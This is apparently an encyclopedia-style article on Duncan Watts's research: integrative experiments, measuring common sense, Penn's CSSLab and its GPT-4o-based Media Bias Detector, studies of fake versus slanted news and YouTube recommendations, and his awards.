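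He gave the Beatles as an example. He guessed that a statistical model trained on every band's record sales might explain 30–40% of the variation in success, but would explain little about the Beatles in particular. A historian can point to Liverpool's skiffle scene, the baby boomers and America's mood after Kennedy's assassination. The historian's account is much more satisfying, but nobody can test it.

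Watts also found a mistake in his critics' argument that imagining people's situations is enough to choose between two models of collective behaviour. In the first model, more participants always make joining more attractive, which the critics thought fitted contributions to a public good. In the second, too much popularity puts people off, which they thought fitted culture. Watts and Dunia López-Pintado had shown mathematically in 2008 that both patterns can occur in both settings, depending on the details.

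Watts has the better case on how to judge explanations, and his critics' mistake strengthens it. But Turco and Zuckerman show that thinking about participants' reasons can reveal where a result will stop applying, a point his 2014 article left out. Watts also goes too far when he says the historian's explanation of the Beatles "cannot be causal", because it could be true even though nobody can rerun the 1960s to confirm it. The two sides still disagree about whether explanations that survive testing will be satisfying. Yamagishi's was, but one success doesn't show how often this happens.

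### Starting from a problem

In January 2017, while still at Microsoft, Watts argued that social science has many theories of the same thing and rarely finds out which is right, which he called the incoherency problem. Granovetter's riot model and a famous 1992 economic model of fads both explain how small shocks can cause large changes in collective behaviour. In Granovetter's model, people respond to how many others have joined, while in the economic model they decide one after another and treat earlier choices as evidence. Each model makes assumptions that would make the other false, yet hardly anyone had noticed in more than 20 years. Big data hadn't solved the problem, and Watts thought physicists entering the field had made it worse by adding models of their own.

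Watts proposed solution-oriented social science, which starts from a practical problem and builds whatever theory is needed to solve it. Western (2016) had called for the same shift seven months earlier in *We need more solution-oriented social science*. Watts added that practical work could repair the field's theories, because a team that needs a working answer has to deal with the contradictions between them. He didn't want all social scientists to work this way. He recommended moderately difficult problems where anyone can see whether a solution works, as with a driverless car. Tools for measuring public sentiment or better systems for hiring might qualify.

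Watts thought that a single research centre could make exciting progress within a decade, and he has been trying to do this at Penn's CSSLab. One difficulty is that a solution can work without anyone knowing why. A hiring system that succeeds at one company may fail at another, and its designers won't predict the failure unless they understand why it worked at the first.

Watts has also tried to bring explanation and prediction together. In a 2017 article in *Science*, he, Jake Hofman and Amit Sharma argued that social scientists had concentrated on explaining behaviour and paid too little attention to how well their explanations predict it. In *Nature* in 2021, Hofman, Watts and ten others sorted research into four types:

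| | The situation stays the same | The situation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Focus on particular factors** | Descriptive: what is going on? | Explanatory: does changing this factor have an effect? |
| **Focus on predicting outcomes** | Predictive: what will happen next in similar conditions? | Integrative: what will happen in conditions nobody has seen? |

An explanatory study can find a real effect that accounts for very little of what happens, and a predictive model can stop being accurate when conditions change. The 2021 article called for more integrative work, which has to both identify the causes and predict the outcomes correctly.

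### Testing many conditions at once

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell complained that his colleagues were playing twenty questions with nature. Each experiment settled one small question, and the answers never added up. Almaatouq, Griffiths, Watts and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* that little has changed. For example, some experiments find that groups outperform the same number of people working alone, and others find that they do worse. The experiments differ in the task, the size of the group, the pay and much else, so nobody can tell which difference matters.

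Their alternative is the integrative experiment. Researchers first list every feature that might matter and treat each possible experiment as one combination of those features. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, far too many to run, so researchers run a sample, fit a model that predicts the results of the rest, and test those predictions with new experiments. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that one such study might cost $2 million and replace decades of separate experiments costing tens of millions. This rough estimate assumes that the researchers listed the right features.

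Many of the published commentaries doubted that they could. Henrik Olsson and Mirta Galesic warned that a list drawn from past studies would inherit their biases. Sebastian Musslick and his co-authors thought the method might commit researchers to existing kinds of experiment before they had explored others. Milena Tsvetkova, of the London School of Economics, liked the idea of mapping past experiments but feared that giant projects would let a few rich universities decide what everyone studies.

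Almaatouq and colleagues replied that the list can change. If two experiments with the same listed features give different results, the list is missing something. They pointed to ways of including more people, such as joint projects between researchers who disagree, but didn't claim to have solved the problem of unequal power. They also admitted to valuing accurate theories over ones that give people a feeling of understanding. Watts had told sociologists they would have to choose between the two.

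According to MIT Sloan (2026), the first full test was a study of public goods games. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. The group earns most if everyone pays in, but each player does better by keeping the money. In some versions, players can pay to reduce others' earnings as punishment, and researchers have argued for decades about whether this helps.

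In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment raised the players' welfare by as much as 43% in some conditions and lowered it by as much as 44% in others. A researcher who had tested only one version could have concluded either that punishment works or that it backfires. The team's models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did, and the most useful thing to know was whether players could communicate. This is strong evidence for the method in a game with clear rules and payoffs, but it is much harder to list the features that matter in a workplace or an election.

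### How common is common sense?

Watts had criticized common sense for more than a decade before he measured it. In "A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense" (2024), Mark Whiting and Watts asked 2,046 people about 50 claims each, from a set of 4,407. The claims came from sources such as proverbs, news reports and databases built to give AI systems common sense. People said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would. A claim counted as more commonsensical if people agreed about it and knew that they agreed.

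Plainly worded, factual claims about the physical world scored highest. People who were good at reading others' feelings tended to have more common sense by this measure, while age and gender made no clear difference.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims. If half of the people shared a tenth of the claims, for instance, that tenth would be the common sense of half the population. They found that, at most, a small fraction of people shared more than a small fraction of the claims. The test is strict, because if each of ten people independently had a 90% chance of accepting a claim, all ten would accept it only about 35% of the time. But politicians also make a strict claim when they call a policy common sense, since they usually mean that any reasonable person would agree with it.

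## What has he built at Penn, and what honors has his work received?

On July 1, 2019, Watts became Penn's Stevens University Professor and its twenty-third Penn Integrates Knowledge professor. Penn created the second title for scholars whose work crosses disciplines, the kind of work Strogatz had thought would never get Watts an academic job. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Duncan Watts*, he holds posts in the Annenberg School for Communication, the computer science department in Engineering, and the department of operations, information and decisions at the Wharton business school. He also has a secondary post in sociology, which he taught at Columbia.

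In practice, the three schools share a lab as well as a professor.

### The Computational Social Science Lab

The schools set up the CSSLab in March 2021 with Watts as director, and students from all three work there. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Duncan Watts Launches Computational Social Science Lab*, he says the lab aims to use computational and social science on practical problems, as he had urged in 2017, and to build data and tools that many researchers can share. Valery Yakubovich, the lab's first executive director, expected answering to three independently minded schools to be especially hard.

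Watts explains the second aim by comparing social science with physics, where researchers build one particle accelerator together and use it for years. Social scientists rarely pool their money like that. The CSSLab is still small for such an ambition. In 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn's Scientific Method Man* reported that the team had 23 students, led by Watts and the current executive director, Jeanne Ruane.

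Two of the CSSLab's four main projects continue the work on integrative experiments and common sense described earlier. The common sense survey now covers several countries. A third project, NOMAD, grew out of the pandemic, when companies gave researchers location data from people's phones. The companies chose what to share and explained little about how they had collected it, so the results were hard to interpret. The lab is building NOMAD, with National Science Foundation funding, as a shared source of location data and methods for analysing it.

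The fourth, the Media Bias Detector, is part of the larger Penn Media Accountability Project. According to CSSLab's *Research* page, the project handles tens of terabytes of television, radio and web content and follows panels of roughly 100,000 media consumers. Much of this data comes from partner companies. Watts also relied on company data at Yahoo and Microsoft, but at Penn he is trying to make more of it available to outsiders.

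Watts also co-directs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, known as Penn MEDIATED, with the law professor Christopher Yoo. In its first year, the center awarded 12 research grants totaling $160,000. With one grant, Watts and three colleagues are studying which crimes the national media cover, because public worry about crime has stayed high while crime rates have fallen. Another pays for an experiment on 21 ways to improve conversations between people who disagree. A third team, which also includes Watts, is tracing what happens to the facts in a news story when people discuss it with a chatbot.

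Outside Penn, he is the founding president of the International Society for Computational Social Science.

### How the Media Bias Detector works

Watts's team started building the Media Bias Detector in January 2024 and released it that June, in time for the first debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It began with ten news outlets, including *The New York Times*, Fox News and Breitbart, and has covered 21 since May 2025.

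The team looks for selection bias, which is slant in the topics an outlet covers, and framing bias, which is slant in how it presents them. The two can overlap. For example, a journalist who writes about high inflation but leaves out rising wages has framed the economy as bad by selecting facts.

Most existing ratings put a whole outlet somewhere between left and right. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Media Bias Detector*, describe a system that works article by article:

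1. Five times a day, software records each outlet's home page and ranks the articles by how prominent they are. It saves the top 30, and the team labels the top 20.
2. A language model picks one topic and one subtopic for each article, from a list of 36 topics and 194 subtopics.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes an explanation of the article's political lean and then scores it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). It scores tone in the same way, from negative to positive, and scores the headline separately.
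4. A model labels each sentence by type (fact, opinion or quotation, for example), by tone and by which party it mentions. "Fact" means only that the sentence makes a factual claim, whether or not the claim is true.
5. Software groups articles about the same event. For October 1, 2024, the day of the vice-presidential debate, it sorted 791 articles into 22 events.

An article's lean score doesn't measure its bias. GPT-4o tends to score an article that supports a social justice movement as Democratic even if it mentions neither party, and such an article may be fair. Watts first planned to rank outlets by bias, but he told The Pennsylvania Gazette that he then realized nobody can measure bias directly. His team can compare outlets with one another but not with the truth. They even considered calling the tool something like "Media Observer".

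People check about 150 topic labels a day. In June 2025 they judged 86.5% of topics and 83.1% of subtopics correct, and many of the errors were close calls, such as "foreign policy" instead of "war". Lean is harder to label. Three doctoral students in communication read 50 articles and fully agreed with GPT-4o's account of the lean 73% of the time and somewhat agreed another 13%.

However, the students saw the model's answer before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it. Haider and colleagues chose this method because several labels can be reasonable for the same article, but they concede that independent labelling would have been more rigorous. The 86% therefore measures how often trained readers found the model's answer acceptable, and they would probably have given the same answer less often if they hadn't seen it.

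### What the 2025 papers report

In 2024 the system collected more than 150,000 articles, over half of them about politics. More than 8,000 covered the presidential race as a contest, with polls and predictions of who would win, compared with about 3,000 on all policy topics combined. Most news was negative, especially political news. Outlets wrote more about the party they opposed than the one they favoured. *The Wall Street Journal* ranked as the most neutral, but it leaned Democratic on the environment and Republican on the Trump administration, differences that a single rating for the whole paper would hide.

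The count of election stories is the most reliable of these results because it depends least on political judgement. Haider and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how much policy coverage there should have been, but the count is hard to reconcile with outlets' promises to inform voters about the issues.

The finding that headlines lean slightly more Republican on average than their articles, possibly because editors want them to, is less certain. Haider and colleagues argue that the headlines' shortness can't be the cause, since their average tone matches that of the articles. But headlines on cheerful topics are less positive than their articles, and some on grim topics are slightly less negative. This would be expected if the model scores short texts closer to zero because they contain less information. The same effect could also explain why political articles lean slightly Democratic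 while their headlines are neutral, but not why business articles are neutral while their headlines lean Republican.

In the other 2025 paper, *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR*, Wang, Haider and colleagues interviewed 13 experts on media and politics and surveyed 150 ordinary news consumers about the tool. The consumers found it useful and generally trusted AI more than the experts did, and both groups wanted people to keep checking it. Finding the tool useful doesn't mean that it changed how they read the news.

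The system still leaves out television, which Watts considers Americans' main source of news. It can't recognize false balance, where an article gives equal weight to claims that don't deserve it, because such an article looks neutral. The labels also depend on one company's models, and Haider and colleagues didn't compare them with anyone else's.

The philosopher Dan Williams goes further and argues that there can't be a science of misleading content. Haider and colleagues sympathize but reply that people who disagree about whether an article is fair can still agree that it is about the economy, sounds positive and favours Democrats. That reply justifies counting these features, but it also means that the Media Bias Detector can't settle whether Watts is right that slanted news does more harm than false news.

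### Is slanted news worse than fake news?

After Trump won the 2016 election, many researchers began studying false stories on social media. Watts and the economist David Rothschild blamed the mainstream press instead. They pointed, for example, to the ten front-page articles *The New York Times* ran about Hillary Clinton's emails shortly before the vote. "You don't need to lie to mislead people," Watts told the Gazette. The articles could all be accurate and still leave readers thinking that nothing else mattered as much.

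Watts first argues that fake news is a tiny fraction of what Americans see. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined records of what Americans watched on television and looked at on computers and phones. News of any kind took up at most 14.2% of the time they spent on media, and they got about five times as much of it from television as online. Fake news took up 0.15% of their media time. That is less than a minute a day, according to *fake news potent impact may be fake news*, CASW's report on a talk Watts gave that year. He said that anyone who considers fake news a terrible problem has to believe that this fraction overwhelms everything else people see.

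Watts accepts the objection that an average can hide a small group who see a great deal of false content. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, he and four colleagues concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low for most people and concentrated in a fringe who seek it out. They wanted platforms held accountable for what that fringe sees.

Another objection is that time spent on fake news is a poor measure of its harm. In *Nature* the same month, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than sceptics think, and cited the false claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The 0.15% figure isn't evidence against their argument, because Allen and colleagues identified fake news by its source and so counted a politician's lie on an ordinary news programme as news.

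In *Science* in 2024, Jennifer Allen, Watts and David Rand estimated how much stories on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get Covid vaccines. They ran experiments to measure how much individual stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, used the results to predict the effect of thousands of others, and multiplied each story's effect by its number of views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false had a larger effect on each viewer, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, many of them from mainstream outlets, had 46 times the total effect of the flagged ones. One was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

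This strongly supports Watts on one subject in one period, though the experiments measured intentions rather than actual vaccinations. It also suggests that slanted news does more harm mainly because many more people see it.

### Do recommendations radicalize people?

Watts thinks critics also blame algorithms too much. In 2021 Homa Hosseinmardi, Watts and colleagues tested a claim many critics made in the late 2010s, that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers to extremist videos. They used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Most news viewing on YouTube was mainstream. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and they tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. CSSLab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* notes that some individuals' viewing did become more radical,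 but the researchers found little evidence that recommendations were the cause.

Browsing records show what people clicked, but not what YouTube offered them. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues instead used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube steers right-wing users to extreme videos. However, automated accounts can't show what a real person would have watched without recommendations.

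*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) combined the two methods. The study started from the real viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of them viewers of far-right news. For each person, four bots (automated accounts) watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the home page.

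On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news.

In a second experiment, bots watched a far-right viewer's videos and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. They faded more slowly from the home page, where a few remained after 90.

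The design is clever, but it doesn't completely separate choice from recommendation. The real people had probably found some of their videos through recommendations, so their histories aren't a pure record of what they wanted. And a bot that takes the top suggestion behaves differently from someone who looks down the list for the most extreme one. The study shows that passively following YouTube's suggestions made viewing more moderate, but it can't rule out that the suggestions helped people already looking for extreme videos to find them.

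The results also come only from the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, which the company said cut the time people spent watching harmful misinformation and "borderline" videos by 50–70%. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, and the experiments from early 2023, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues make no claim about the earlier system. The 2021 study covers the earlier period but does not include the recommendations themselves.

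In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) later tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got balanced suggestions after each video, while others got suggestions of which three out of four took the same side as the video. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments don't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a few vulnerable people.

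Evidence from TikTok suggests the opposite. For *Normalizing toxicity*, a 2025 study, researchers set up test accounts modelled on different types of young men. Within five days, the share of misogynistic videos in the accounts' feeds rose from 13% to 56%. The study had no equivalent of Watts's comparison bots, so it can't show what real teenagers would have watched otherwise. But TikTok plays one recommended video after another, which gives users less choice than YouTube's lists do, so a finding about YouTube may not apply to TikTok.

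In 2026, researchers working with Meta's data reported that 49 deceptive networks had reached at least 40 million Americans on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. According to Penn MEDIATED, posts from these networks made up 0.3% of what those users saw.

Watts himself suspects television, where no YouTube-style algorithm chooses people's channels for them. He and Yoo write that 17% of Americans were in partisan echo chambers on television between 2016 and 2019, compared with 4% of those who got their news mainly online.

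### Awards and elections

Watts's early awards came from physicists and complexity scientists, while his later ones came more often from organizations that cover all of science. The National Academy of Sciences elected him to its social and political sciences section, with computer science as his secondary field.

Two organizations abbreviated as AAAS have honored Watts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, made him a fellow in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society founded in 1780, elected him in 2026 as one of 252 new members, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *John L. Jackson, Jr., Duncan J. Watts, and Michael E. Mann Elected* (2026).

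| Year | Body | Award and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | German Physical Society | Young Scientist Award, for applying physics to society and the economy |
| 2013 | Lagrange-CRT Foundation | Lagrange Prize, for complexity science |
| 2014 | Annenberg School, University of Southern California | Everett M. Rogers Award, for research on social networks and collective behaviour |
| 2018 | Network Science Society | Inaugural fellow, for contributions to network science |
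| 2020 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, to support research |
| 2021 | American Association for the Advancement of Science | Fellow, for contributions to science |
| 2023 | National Academy of Sciences | Member, for "distinguished and continuing achievements in original research" |
| 2026 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Member, for contributions to the sciences |
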